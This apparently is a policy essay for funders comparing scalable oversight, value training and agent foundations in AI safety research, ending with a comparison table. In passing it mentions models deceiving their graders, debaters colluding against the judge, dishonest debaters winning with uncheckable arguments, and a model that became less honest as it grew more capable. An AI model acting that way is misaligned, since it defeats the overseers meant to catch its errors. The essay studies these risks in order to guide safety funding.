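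The reply is right about benchmarks, but the example was chosen with hindsight, after it had succeeded. Shannon's paper also described a limited-search version that others could build, and a funder can reasonably ask theorists for a similar step. Theoretical work on debate has come closer to providing one. Experiments with human debaters turned up misleading arguments whose flaw nobody could locate. In 2025, about five years after the problem became known, theorists published a new form of debate designed to reduce that risk.

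A fair test could use AI's new strength in mathematics. Theorists would publish, say, 50 precisely stated problems, explaining what a solution to each would let a developer do or predict, and AI systems would try to solve them. If they solved 20 and no method or forecast changed, a shortage of proofs was not holding the field back, and its questions were probably badly chosen. If even one solution led to a correct and surprising forecast about a real model, including a small one, the field would deserve more funding. Theorists who can't yet state their problems precisely could ask for more time, but they should say how much.

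### What each direction needs from the others

Value training relies on oversight to grade the model's answers. When a grader approves a wrong answer, training reinforces the error, so a critic that catches such errors improves the training as well as the grading. Oversight also depends on value training, because debaters might cooperate against the judge, and oversight in stages works only if each overseer is trustworthy. Interpretability could help with both by showing whether a model's arguments match what it internally represents as true.

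Theory could provide assurances that experiments can't. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 outline of a safety case for debate. The case requires accurate grades, and it assumes that training settles on honest behaviour and that dishonest debaters can't win with arguments too complex to check.

Oversight could succeed alone for a while, on work where people can check every important action before it takes effect. Value training could succeed alone if models learn what people meant from imperfect grades, but without some form of oversight nobody could confirm that they had. Theory can't make a system safe until someone uses it to design one, though a proof that a method cannot work could save years of effort.

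These links affect how much a funder gains by spreading money across several directions. Suppose two directions each have a 40% chance of working. If either would be enough and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 64%. If both fail for the same reason, such as models learning to deceive their graders, that chance is 40%. If success requires both and they are independent, the chance of success is 16%.

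On present evidence, oversight should get the largest share of new public money of the three areas, mainly for tests that use human judges and tasks that are hard to check. AI companies already have a commercial reason to pay for value training, so outside funders can do more good by testing it independently. Agent foundations deserves a small group with secure funding and a published list of problems.

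| Question | Scalable oversight | Value training | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it forecast? | Judges do better with a critic than with one adviser, which held for some pairs of models | Models that learn reasons handle unfamiliar cases better | Little so far about real models |
| Does its benefit last as capability rises? | It shrinks as the gap between overseer and model widens | Uneven: GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable but less honest | Unknown, though its proofs would not depend on a model's size |
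| Which input will run short? | Judges who can check a critic's claims | Correct grades on hard tasks | Well-chosen questions |
| Would anyone see it fail? | Yes, where someone knows the right answer | Only if the model misbehaves in tests | Not from slow progress alone |
| Could it succeed alone? | For a time, where checking is quick and cheap | Possibly, but nobody could confirm it | No |
| What result by the end of 2027 should reduce its funding? | Critics don't help judges on proofs beyond the experts' level | Learning the reasons gives no advantage in unfamiliar cases | AI systems solve many of the listed problems and no method or forecast changes |
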